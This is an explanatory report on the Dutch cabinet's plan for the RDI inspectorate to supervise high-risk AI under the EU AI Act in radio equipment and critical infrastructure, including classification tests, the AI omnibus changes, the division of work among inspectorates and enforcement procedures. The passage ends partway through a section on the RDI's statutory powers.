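# The Dutch RDI's planned supervision of high-risk AI in products and critical infrastructure

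## Which AI systems would the RDI supervise?

The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), or Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, is the Ministry of Economic Affairs' inspectorate for telecoms, radio spectrum and digital infrastructure. In April 2026 the Dutch cabinet proposed that it help enforce the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. The RDI would supervise high-risk AI systems, meaning those that must meet the Act's strict requirements, in radio equipment and part of the country's critical infrastructure. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, would supervise most other uses of AI. The inspectorates that already check other products would supervise the AI in them.

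This plan is not yet law. The state secretary for economic affairs described it in a letter to parliament on 20 April 2026, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). On the same day, the cabinet opened a consultation on the draft implementation act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so companies must obey it whatever the Dutch parliament does. But Dutch inspectors will get their task and powers under it only once the implementation act has passed and taken effect.

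### What the RDI already inspects

The RDI allocates radio frequencies and tracks down interference. According to its annual report, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*, in 2025 it measured mobile coverage in 36 municipalities and raised the fines for contractors who hit cables and pipes while digging. Before the NATO summit that June, it had owners switch off solar installations within 1,500 metres of about ten emergency-service antennas, because the equipment around solar panels can disturb police and ambulance radios. The RDI also supervises the cybersecurity of organisations that provide essential services. The Cyberbeveiligingswet, the Dutch law implementing the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, adds thousands of organisations to those it supervises.

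Of the RDI's work, its product inspections are closest to what the AI Act would require of it. Under EU product law, a manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets European requirements. Many products go on sale without any outside check of that claim, but some first need a third-party conformity assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. A market surveillance authority selects products that are already on the market or on their way to it, reviews their paperwork, tests the ones it distrusts, and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them.

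The RDI calls this a system of trust, but a large part of the goods it helped check at Schiphol airport in the second quarter of 2025 was unreliable. It spent eleven days there with Customs and the consumer product inspectorate, checking goods from very large online platforms, mostly electronics and toys. Some products lacked documents, a Dutch manual or a correct CE mark. Others failed technical requirements, with a possible risk of fire or network disturbance.

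The RDI says it has supervised AI since 2021, and it can already examine algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and secure under older laws, which cover the network or the device. The AI Act adds requirements for the AI system itself, such as how its developer manages data and risks.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

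Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. The AI Act applies directly alongside the product laws in Section A of Annex I, but for those in Section B it works mostly through later rules for each sector.

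The use route, in Article 6(2), starts from Annex III, which covers eight areas and lists about thirty uses, such as assessing students or judging whether someone qualifies for a loan. This route applies whether or not the system is part of a physical product. Both routes have further conditions and exceptions, which decide many real cases.

The route also affects who supervises. Under the AI Act, the authority that already checks a Section A product also checks the AI in it by default. A member state may depart from this if it gives reasons, but the cabinet saw no reason to. The Netherlands had more freedom for Annex III, apart from special independence requirements in fields such as policing, migration and the courts. The cabinet settled on a total of ten market surveillance authorities.

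### Radio equipment, but not machinery or toys

In a letter, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat divided twelve product groups among five inspectorates: the RDI, the NVWA (food and consumer products), the NLA (labour), the ILT (environment and transport) and the IGJ (health care).

| Product group | Planned supervisor |
|---|---|
| Machinery | NVWA (consumer), NLA (professional) |
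| Toys | NVWA |
| Recreational craft and personal watercraft | ILT |
| Lifts and their safety components | NLA |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | NLA |
| **Radio equipment** | **RDI** |
| Pressure equipment | NLA |
| Cableway installations | ILT |
| Personal protective equipment | NVWA (consumer), NLA (professional) |
| Gas appliances | NVWA |
| Medical devices | IGJ |
| In vitro diagnostic medical devices | IGJ |

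The RDI has one of the twelve rows. Under the plan, AI in toys would go to the NVWA. AI in machinery would go to the NVWA if consumers use the machinery and to the NLA if professionals do. Descriptions of the RDI as the future supervisor of AI in these products therefore do not match the plan.

The RDI's one row in the cabinet's table is the Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU), which covers devices that send or receive radio signals. These include phones, Wi-Fi routers and many household goods that contain a radio. A talking doll with Wi-Fi is both a toy and radio equipment. The cabinet says it wants to avoid having several supervisors look at the same product, but its table lists each product law separately and has no rule for products that fall under two of them. The RDI may therefore deal with some toys because of their radios, although the NVWA would remain the supervisor for toys.

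The machinery row is out of date. The cabinet drew up its table in April 2026, while the EU institutions were still negotiating changes to the AI Act. Those changes became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It removed machinery from Section A of Annex I and added the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) to Section B.

Little of the AI Act still applies to AI in machinery beyond the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions and the closing provisions. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which supervisors advise developers, will apply only once machinery law contains the AI requirements. The European Commission has to add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation's list of health and safety requirements. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including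 those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EU legislators said they wanted to keep the level of protection consistent while sparing manufacturers two overlapping laws.

This leaves eleven Section A product groups in the Dutch table. The NVWA and the NLA would presumably still inspect machines containing AI, but under machinery law rather than as supervisors under the AI Act. The April text of the draft implementation act does not yet reflect the change. Its amendment to the Warenwet, the Dutch law on consumer goods, still refers to machinery as point 1 of Section A, a point that the omnibus deleted. The cabinet announced in April that it would incorporate the omnibus into the bill where necessary. The change does not give the RDI a role in supervising machinery, and radio equipment remains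 point 6 of Section A.

### A share of critical infrastructure

The RDI's second area comes from the use route. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems that are meant to serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For the meaning of "critical digital infrastructure" the AI Act points to the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities (2022/2557). The list there runs:

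- internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other
- providers of the domain name system, and registries of top-level domains such as .nl
- cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks
- trust services, for example those behind electronic signatures
- public communications networks and publicly available communications services

The RDI would share supervision of point 2 of Annex III, critical infrastructure, with the ILT. The cabinet has not said how they would divide it, and its table of Annex III areas lists only "RDI or ILT", depending on the domain. Under Article 2.2(2)(b) of the draft implementation act, the minister of economic affairs, in agreement with the other minister concerned, would assign categories of critical infrastructure to each authority. This would be done in a ministerial regulation, which a minister can issue without a separate act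 of parliament. The regulation needs the implementation act as its legal basis, so it cannot take effect before the act does.

The current work of the RDI and the ILT suggests how they might divide these sectors. The ILT is the likely supervisor for road traffic and water because it belongs to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management. The RDI would probably take digital infrastructure, where it already works, and plausibly gas and electricity, since it has taken part in a European working group on energy under the NIS2 directive. Heating is harder to place. The plan does not yet name the AI supervisor for water or heat networks.

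Other authorities would supervise the rest of Annex III. The AP would cover most of it, including education, employment and law enforcement. The two financial supervisors would cover credit scoring and insurance premiums in the financial sector, and the courts would have their own supervisors.

The European Commission also supervises some AI systems, though mostly not ones that would fall to the RDI. Under the AI omnibus, its AI Office has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its language model. There are exceptions for AI related to Annex I products and for the critical infrastructure uses in point 2 of Annex III, which are the RDI's two areas. For example, if a large AI developer sold a control system for telecom networks that ran on its own model, and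 the system counted as high-risk under point 2, supervision would remain national. The exceptions do not cover AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, which the AI Office supervises in any case.

### Why the bill names a minister

The draft implementation act lists "Onze Minister" (Our Minister) among the authorities, rather than the RDI. The bill defines this as the minister of economic affairs and climate. For critical infrastructure, it adds the minister of infrastructure and water management, whose inspectorate is the ILT.

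The bill can name the AP and the financial supervisors because they have powers of their own. The RDI is part of its ministry, so the powers legally belong to the minister, who appoints officials to exercise them and announces the appointment in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. Dutch legislators have used the same arrangement for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where the minister is formally the market surveillance authority but the RDI fills that role in practice.

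The minister's powers in the RDI's two areas would also come from different laws. Those for critical infrastructure would come from the implementation act, and those for radio equipment from the Telecommunicatiewet, the telecoms law that already governs such devices and that the bill amends to include these powers. For the other product groups, the cabinet likewise uses the law that each group's inspectorate already works with.

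The same "Our Minister" also covers some tasks outside the two areas. The RDI would be the central contact point for the AI Act in the Netherlands, both for the Commission and for anyone with a question about supervision. Together with the AP, it would coordinate the work of all the Dutch authorities. RDI officials would also assess organisations that want to become notified bodies for biometric AI, such as systems that recognise faces or emotions. The AP would supervise the biometric systems themselves.

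### When the rules start to apply

The AI omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national supervisors were running late. The rules for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The RDI would therefore start with AI in critical infrastructure and add AI in radio equipment eight months later.

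Even then, much existing AI would stay outside the RDI's reach. A high-risk system that is already on the market or in service on the relevant date comes under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Only the first unit of a given type and model has to be on the market or in service by then. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first router of a model in July 2028, it can keep selling new units for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The same holds for a safety system that a grid operator takes into use before December 2027, and such systems tend to stay in place for a long time. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline may matter for road traffic in particular.

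## Why was the RDI chosen for these categories?

The RDI would get its two areas for different reasons. It would supervise radio equipment under a default rule in the AI Act. The Act has no such default for critical infrastructure, where the cabinet chose the RDI and the ILT because it thinks they already know the field.

### The default for products

Article 74(3) of the AI Act makes the existing supervisor of a Section A product the default supervisor of the AI in that product. The RDI already enforces the Radio Equipment Directive, so it is the default supervisor for AI in radio equipment. A member state that departs from the default must ensure coordination with the existing product supervisors. The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat gave two reasons for keeping the default. The inspectorates already have powers over these products, and the cabinet wanted to prevent several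 of them from supervising the same product.

The default also largely explains why the Dutch list is so long. Five of the ten proposed authorities are the existing product inspectorates. Two more, the AFM (financial markets) and De Nederlandsche Bank (the central bank), are on the list because the Act has a similar default for financial institutions. To create a single national AI authority, the Netherlands would have had to set both defaults aside.

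### Critical infrastructure and the three advices

For the uses in Annex III, the cabinet chose an existing supervisor where an area fit that supervisor's expertise and powers, and gave most of the rest to the AP. It decided that critical infrastructure met this condition, but gave little evidence. The cabinet's letter mentions that the RDI can already examine algorithms in telecom networks, but includes no comparable example for gas or electricity.

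More of the reasoning comes from the supervisors themselves. Ministers had asked the RDI, which chaired a working group on AI supervision, and the AP, which coordinates the supervision of algorithms, to advise on how to divide the work among supervisors. They sent three sets of advice between November 2023 and November 2024, so the RDI helped write the recommendation that gave it these tasks. Twenty other supervisors worked on the second set, and the Inspectieraad, the council of Dutch inspectorates, approved all three.

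AP and RDI published their first advice, *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening*, on 7 November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. They advised that the five product inspectorates should keep supervising their products, because they know the sectors and because building on existing roles makes a complicated law simpler. For the uses in Annex III, they left open whether each area should go to the closest sector supervisor or to one broad market surveillance authority that would draw on that supervisor's knowledge. Most of these areas lay outside the reach of the five product inspectorates. AP and RDI named critical infrastructure as an exception, but did not yet say which inspectorate should supervise it.

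The second advice, dated 16 May 2024 and made public that June, did not change the division of products. The RDI's English summary, *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*, gives the example of toys, which the NVWA would keep inspecting even if they contain AI. For infrastructure, the advisers now proposed the RDI and the ILT.

The full text of the second advice, an annex to AP and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), explains why most sector supervisors should not be the market surveillance authority for AI in their own sector. An education inspectorate sees how schools use AI, but a market surveillance authority must also deal with a system's developers, importers and distributors, who may have nothing else to do with schools, and be able to take the system off the market. Most sector supervisors would need a much wider mandate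 and new specialist staff to do this. The RDI and the ILT are better placed because they already do market surveillance of products and are also the sector supervisors for critical infrastructure. Both were already on the list of authorities for AI in products, so giving them critical infrastructure as well did not add any authorities.

The advisers then proposed that in most cases the ILT would take road traffic and water supply, and the RDI would take digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity. Each would follow the boundaries of its existing work rather than the exact wording of the category, and they would consult each other on borderline cases. The advisers still wanted to look at a possible link with the work of the supervisors SodM (mining and gas extraction) and the ANVS (nuclear safety).

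The AI Act was already in force when the third advice came out on 7 November 2024. In it, AP and RDI repeated the division of products in a table but warned that the table would not settle every case. For example, a machine for professional use falls under the NLA, but if its AI fails and the machine produces unsafe food, the NVWA has an interest too. AP and RDI could not yet say which of the two would be responsible. They proposed that the RDI, in consultation with the other supervisors, take up any AI system that does not fall within a single product supervisor's domain. The RDI would need a new legal power for this, and it was still undecided whether it would enforce the rules itself or leave part of the enforcement to the others.

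The third advice also includes a point that weakens the argument from existing expertise. The AI Act defines critical infrastructure differently from NIS2 and the directive on critical entities, so some organisations that count as critical under those laws can use AI without meeting the high-risk requirements. The organisations the RDI knows from its cybersecurity work are therefore not quite the ones whose AI it would supervise. An inspector who knows how an energy company protects its network from hackers also does not necessarily know whether an AI system will shut a valve in time.

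The cabinet wrote that it had largely adopted the advice, without listing the exceptions. For products, it followed the advice row by row. For infrastructure, it chose the same two inspectorates but left the division between them to a later ministerial regulation, so the advisers' proposal to give heating to the RDI has not yet been adopted. The cabinet's letter also omits the proposed special power for systems that cross domains, but keeps the coordinating roles for the RDI and the AP. In a more visible departure from the advice, the cabinet chose supervisors from within the judiciary for AI in the courts, where the advisers had proposed the AP.

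### Ten supervisors for one law

The main argument for spreading supervision is that companies keep an inspectorate they know. A router manufacturer that already deals with the RDI about radio interference would also deal with it about AI, and the inspectors know the product and how it tends to fail. The AP and the RDI wanted the supervisors to sort out the AI Act's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to companies.

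But the cabinet used nearly the opposite argument for most of Annex III. It gave that work to the AP to avoid fragmentation, warning that several sector supervisors would otherwise each have to build new expertise in AI and market surveillance. The two positions are partly compatible, because a lift inspector already knows market surveillance and has to learn about AI, while a school inspector would have to learn both. Still, both inspectors' organisations would find it equally hard to recruit AI specialists.

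Five party groups in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, pressed the cabinet on this in 2026. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the VVD objected that the cabinet had set out its choice to spread supervision but given no reason for it. That is a fair criticism of the April letter, but the defaults in the AI Act supply much of the missing reason. A draft record of the exchange, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, leaves the date of the government's answers blank. The April letter and the advisory reports address some of the same questions.

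D66, the CDA and JA21 all worried that ten authorities would interpret the same law differently. D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint guidelines on interpretation and enforcement, and JA21 asked how the two could force the others to coordinate. According to the cabinet's letter, coordination is meant to promote a uniform reading of the law, the exchange of good practice and joint investigations. The letter gives neither authority the power to overrule another, and the AP and the RDI had not wanted it. Their first advice described the coordination as "facilitating" and left final responsibility with each supervisor. If the NVWA and the RDI disagreed about what the Act requires of a data set, they would have to resolve it between themselves.

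JA21 also asked who would lead when powers overlap, and how supervisors would settle a dispute. The AP and RDI had proposed a cooperation agreement between all the supervisors, with a basis in the implementation act. It would cover overlapping powers, the interpretation of terms and the handling of disagreements. Supervisors would warn each other before intervening, and companies would not get the same request for information twice. This procedure is sensible, but it depends on the supervisors agreeing, and JA21 had asked what happens when they don't.

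The CDA asked how companies and citizens would find the right supervisor. The cabinet's answer is the central contact point at the RDI, which can at least direct them. D66 and JA21 both raised the scarcity of expertise. The advisers proposed that every product supervisor learn enough to judge the effect of AI in its own field and turn to the RDI for specialist knowledge. Five inspectorates would then not each have to hire a full team of AI specialists, but the other supervisors would depend on the RDI's capacity, and the advisers had not yet worked out how much help each would need.

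### A doll with Wi-Fi

The CDA also asked how the cabinet would prevent gaps and overlaps where AI, product safety and sector rules meet. The talking doll with Wi-Fi is an example of possible overlap because it is both a toy and radio equipment. If it had built-in AI that counted as high-risk, Article 74(3) would lead to the NVWA through toy law and to the RDI through radio law. If only one of the two laws made the AI high-risk, that law's supervisor would be the natural choice. If both did, the cabinet's plan would not show which inspectorate should take the lead.

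The doll already has two supervisors, the NVWA for the toy and the RDI for the radio. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025), the explanatory memorandum to the Dutch bill for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the RDI also enforces the cybersecurity requirements for wireless devices. The AI Act's default could at most avoid adding a third supervisor, and the doll would get one anyway, because the cabinet wants the AP to supervise some of the Act's other rules in nearly every sector. One requires that a chatbot's users know they are dealing with AI. Another bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which matters for a product that talks to small children.

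| What the inspector would check in the doll | Planned or current supervisor |
|---|---|
| Toy safety | NVWA |
| Radio requirements | RDI |
| High-risk AI requirements | NVWA, RDI or both |
| Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI | AP |
| Banned AI practices | AP |
| Use of personal data | AP |

The cabinet is bringing in the AP because these rules apply across sectors and the disclosure rule takes different technical knowledge from the high-risk requirements. The plan therefore settles who enforces each set of rules, but a single product can still have more than one supervisor. For cases involving both the NVWA and the RDI, the advisers' proposal for systems that cross domains would have made the RDI responsible for taking up the case. Without it, the two inspectorates have to arrange this between themselves. They have worked side by side before, as at Schiphol in 2025, but in a joint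 check each can apply its own law, whereas here they would be applying the same requirements to the same AI.

### Cybersecurity goes with the AI

The answer for the doll would also affect who checks its security against hackers. The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must build these products securely and fix vulnerabilities for as long as the products are expected to be in use. The RDI is the planned Dutch supervisor for the act. The Tweede Kamer memorandum justifies this choice by the RDI's experience with the Radio Equipment Directive, whose cybersecurity requirements will move into the new act.

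Under Article 52(14) of the Cyber Resilience Act, if a product is also a high-risk AI system, the authority that supervises it under the AI Act also supervises its cybersecurity, in cooperation with the regular cybersecurity supervisor where appropriate. This changes nothing in the RDI's own two areas, where the RDI would have both tasks anyway, but elsewhere it takes products away from the RDI. For example, the RDI would be responsible for the cybersecurity of an ordinary Wi-Fi doll, but that responsibility could move to the NVWA if the manufacturer added high-risk AI. Similarly, the NLA would check the cybersecurity of a lift with high-risk AI, and the AP would do so for exam-grading software that a school installs on its own computers. The IGJ would gain no such task, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

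The cabinet chose the RDI for product cybersecurity because of its expertise, but Article 52(14) would give some of the more complicated products to inspectorates with less expertise. The Dutch parliament cannot change an EU regulation, but it could perhaps use the exception in Article 74(3) to make the RDI the AI supervisor for certain connected products. The NVWA would then no longer supervise the AI in connected toys, and the toys' manufacturers would no longer have the supervisor they know.

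The RDI raised the overlap between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act a year before the cabinet presented its plan for the AI Act. In March 2025 it tested whether it could carry out and enforce the Dutch bill for the Cyber Resilience Act. RDI's *Resultaat UHT Uitvoeringswet verordening cyberweerbaarheid* (2025) concludes that it could, provided the ministry dealt with several points. One was that products with high-risk AI must meet the cybersecurity requirements of both acts. The RDI cited Article 52(14) without objecting to it, asked the ministry to take the overlap into account in the implementation act for the AI Act, and offered to help find problems early.

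It was worried, too, that manufacturers also covered by the Cyberbeveiligingswet could have to report incidents under several laws, with different deadlines and levels of detail, and possibly to different offices. The Cyber Resilience Act alone requires a manufacturer to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The cabinet's letter of April 2026 does not mention that act, even though the cabinet's choice of AI supervisors also determines who checks the cybersecurity of these products.

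## When would a system count as high-risk, and what could the RDI do about it?

Few radio devices are likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Since the omnibus, the test depends on whether radio law requires an outside check of the device for health and safety reasons, which it almost never does. The test for critical infrastructure is also narrow, but some systems clearly meet it, such as one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre.

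### Three steps for radio equipment

Under Article 6(1), AI in a radio device is high-risk only if all of the following are true:

1. The Radio Equipment Directive covers the device.
2. The AI is a safety component of the device, or is itself the product.
3. The directive requires a third-party conformity assessment of the device, and not solely because of risks that have nothing to do with health and safety.

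Almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth passes the first step. The second step allows for AI that is itself the product, but this will rarely matter because a program on its own neither sends nor receives radio signals. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text from May 2026, AI can also be high-risk if it arrives after the device has left the factory, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

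### Safety components after the omnibus

Safety components include parts that fulfil a "safety function", a term that the AI Act originally left unexplained. The European Union's legislators feared that this vagueness would make too much AI high-risk, so in the omnibus they tied the term to the part's intended purpose. They kept the rule for parts whose failure causes danger. They also added Article 6(1a), which says that AI is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

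The provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name, decides the system's intended purpose. The instructions, technical documentation and advertising are the evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises its camera as a fire detector has therefore given it a safety function, even if the manual never mentions fire.

Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives two examples from gas appliances. AI that tunes a burner to save fuel has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when a household wants heating is not a safety component, since the worst outcome of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

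The Commission reasons the same way about smart thermostats that fall under the Radio Equipment Directive. It expects most AI in thermostats, washing machines, fridges and televisions to fall outside the definition, with possible exceptions such as smart door locks and child locks. The draft gives no product count, and this expectation is the closest it comes to estimating how much consumer AI the product rules would cover.

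The wording of Article 6(1b) leaves room for dispute. It mentions health and safety but not property, which the main definition protects. If a fault in a convenience feature could flood a kitchen but not hurt anyone, the manufacturer could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the feature. Article 6(1b) also covers AI whose failure "would" endanger people, while the Commission's draft, written before the final omnibus text, often uses "could".

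Trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that any further narrowing of the definition of high-risk AI could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition should still cover it, because a system that brakes for a pedestrian has a safety purpose and its failure puts people in danger.

### When radio law demands an outside check

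The third step excludes far more radio equipment than the second. Under Article 17 of the Radio Equipment Directive, whether a manufacturer must use a notified body depends on the requirement at issue and often on whether the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. European standards organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

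| Requirement in the directive | Does it call for a notified body? | Could it make AI high-risk from August 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | No | No |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | No | No |
| Efficient use of radio spectrum | Yes, unless the maker fully applies harmonised standards | Only if the risk affects health and safety |
| Protection of networks, privacy and against fraud | Yes, with the same exception | No, repealed by then |
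| Access to emergency services | Yes, with the same exception | Possibly |

Applying harmonised standards does not by itself exempt a product from high-risk status. If a law lets manufacturers forgo a notified body only when they apply these standards, the European Commission considers the product already under extra scrutiny, and considers that enough to classify it as high-risk.

Recital 20 of the omnibus also separates classification from procedure. A manufacturer whose product uses high-risk AI does not have to hire a notified body if radio law lets it assess the product itself. But under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer that relies on this standards-based option must also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, it would need a notified body.

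The bigger change is the new Article 6(1c). A product no longer passes the third step if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The article gives radio spectrum and interference as examples. Yet manufacturers may assess their own products against the directive's safety requirement, the only one in radio law directly about safety, even without harmonised standards, as the Commission's draft notes in a footnote. That requirement therefore never calls for a notified body, and most of the requirements that do are not about safety.

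The radio cybersecurity rules might also have made some AI systems high-risk, since a hacked device can be dangerous. Delegated Regulation 2022/30 has applied these rules to certain groups of radio equipment since 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals them from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over. That is almost eight months before the AI rules for products start. The Cyber Resilience Act is not in Annex I, so an outside check under that act does not make AI high-risk. The repeal probably reduces the number of high-risk systems only a little, because Article 6(1c) would have excluded most of these cases anyway. The RDI can still enforce the old requirements for equipment that came onto the market while they applied.

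Access to emergency services is the most plausible remaining trigger for high-risk status. EU rules require smartphones to pass on a caller's location in an emergency, which is clearly linked to health. Interference risks could also count, because Article 6(1c) excludes them only if they "do not affect health and safety".

It would be odd if no radio device could qualify, because the legislators took machinery out of Section A but left radio equipment in. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the companion text on listed uses, also names radio equipment among the products whose AI may be high-risk. Both drafts predate the final text of Article 6(1c), so the Commission would have to address this question in the final guidelines.

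### Hypothetical pair: a smoke alarm and a battery optimiser

Suppose a company sells a wireless smoke alarm that uses AI to judge whether particles in the air come from a fire or from burnt toast. The AI is a safety component, because it is meant to warn people of fire and they could die if it fails to do so. But the alarm may still fail the third step, because radio law does not require an outside check of its safety, and a check of its use of spectrum would normally not count.

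The company's best argument for staying out of the high-risk category is therefore about the radio, not how dangerous the AI is. If the alarms warn each other by radio, the RDI could counter that the radio risk does affect safety, because interference could stop the bedroom alarm from sounding when there is a fire in the kitchen. EU law on construction products requires an outside check of household smoke alarms, but that law is not in Annex I either.

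Suppose a phone has AI that saves battery power by pausing apps its owner seldom uses. This AI fails the second step because it serves performance, and a fault would at worst delay a message or drain the battery. If it also controlled the charging current, and a fault could set the phone on fire, it would be a safety component.

The rule on emergency calls might then make the phone pass the third step as well, because the test in Article 6(1) is whether the product, not the AI, needs an outside assessment. On a literal reading, AI that manages a phone's charging could be high-risk while the AI in a smoke alarm is not. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this, which is a good reason for the Commission to include a radio example in its final guidelines.

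### The test for critical infrastructure

To count as high-risk, AI in critical infrastructure must be a safety component in one of the sectors listed in point 2 of Annex III. No outside check of the product is necessary for this classification. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft also requires that the authorities have designated the organisation using the AI as a "critical entity" under the EU directive on the resilience of such entities. The same software could then be high-risk in one data centre and not in another. An operator does not have to tell its supplier about the designation, and can instead demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. The RDI will therefore not always be able to tell from the product alone whether the rules apply.

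Recital 55 of the AI Act defines a safety component of critical infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Components that serve only cybersecurity do not count, although in ordinary products they can if their failure would put people in danger.

McCann FitzGerald list the Commission's examples, which mostly depend on whether the AI has a direct protective role:

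| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud centre | Predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Giving insights without changing traffic management |
| Electricity | Spotting anomalies in data on grid stability | Forecasting demand, with safety handled separately |
| Gas | – | Predicting maintenance, with independent safety systems |
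| Heating | – | Patrol robots that only detect problems |

The distinction between high-risk and other systems is not always easy to follow. A patrol robot in a heating plant is not high-risk, because it can only detect problems. AI for surveillance and perimeter protection of electricity infrastructure is high-risk, even though a camera that detects an intruder at a substation does not stop the intruder either.

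Article 6(3) also gives providers of AI for the uses in Annex III an exception that does not exist for products. They may decide that their system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but they must document this assessment and register the system. McCann FitzGerald expect the exception to matter little in infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a site does more than a narrow supporting task. If a provider does use the exception, the RDI could ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

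### Hypothetical pair: fire suppression and traffic routing

Suppose an AI system in a designated data centre reads the smoke and heat sensors and decides when to release extinguishing gas. That system is almost certainly high-risk. Recital 55 mentions systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and this one also acts on the alarm. The servers can run without it, but a fire can spread if it fails, and it can injure someone in the room if it releases gas by mistake.

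A second AI system in the same building only chooses the routes data takes across the network. It is part of how the network functions and does not protect anything physical, so on the reasoning of recital 55 it is not a safety component. The Commission's draft also excludes network optimisation.

A routing error that cuts off emergency calls is the difficult case, because it could kill people without damaging the building. Article 6(1b) covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and does not require the danger to be direct. Recital 55 does refer to direct protection, but recitals only help interpret articles and cannot override them. The RDI could therefore argue that some routing systems are high-risk, though the Commission's examples would count against that argument.

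### What happens to a faulty system

Suppose the fire-suppression AI fails to respond to smoke in a data centre in 2029, with the Dutch implementation act in force. The RDI might first hear of this from the provider, who must report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

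Once the RDI has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The provider has to cooperate. The RDI can demand the technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. It can also demand the source code if documents and tests are not enough to judge compliance.

If the system does not comply, the RDI must order the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The RDI sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have. For AI, a recall can mean disabling the software instead of sending it back. A data centre cannot just turn off its fire protection, so in this case the RDI might sensibly order a corrected version, with conventional detectors used in the meantime.

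If the problem extends beyond the Netherlands, the RDI informs the Commission and the other member states of its findings and of what it has ordered. The company must then correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU. If the company does not act in time, the RDI must itself provisionally ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system, and notify the Commission and the other member states.

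They have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified. Article 82 also lets the RDI order a company to remove the risk from a system that meets every requirement but still turns out to be dangerous.

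The steps for radio equipment would be similar but might come from a different law. Under Article 74(4) of the AI Act, the procedures in product law replace those in Articles 79 to 83 if the product-law procedures offer equivalent protection. The Radio Equipment Directive has its own procedure for evaluation, correction and notification, which gives the company a "reasonable period" instead of the 15-day limit. But the Dutch bill makes some breaches of Article 79 punishable for radio equipment too, so its drafters seem to expect that article to apply at least in part.

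### Two statutes for one inspectorate

The RDI's powers in its two areas would come from different laws, so inspectors would need to know which area a case belongs to before using them. The draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* covers infrastructure in chapters 2 and 3 and radio equipment in Article 8.2, which amends the Telecommunicatiewet.

Chapter 3 sets out three far-reaching powers for infrastructure:

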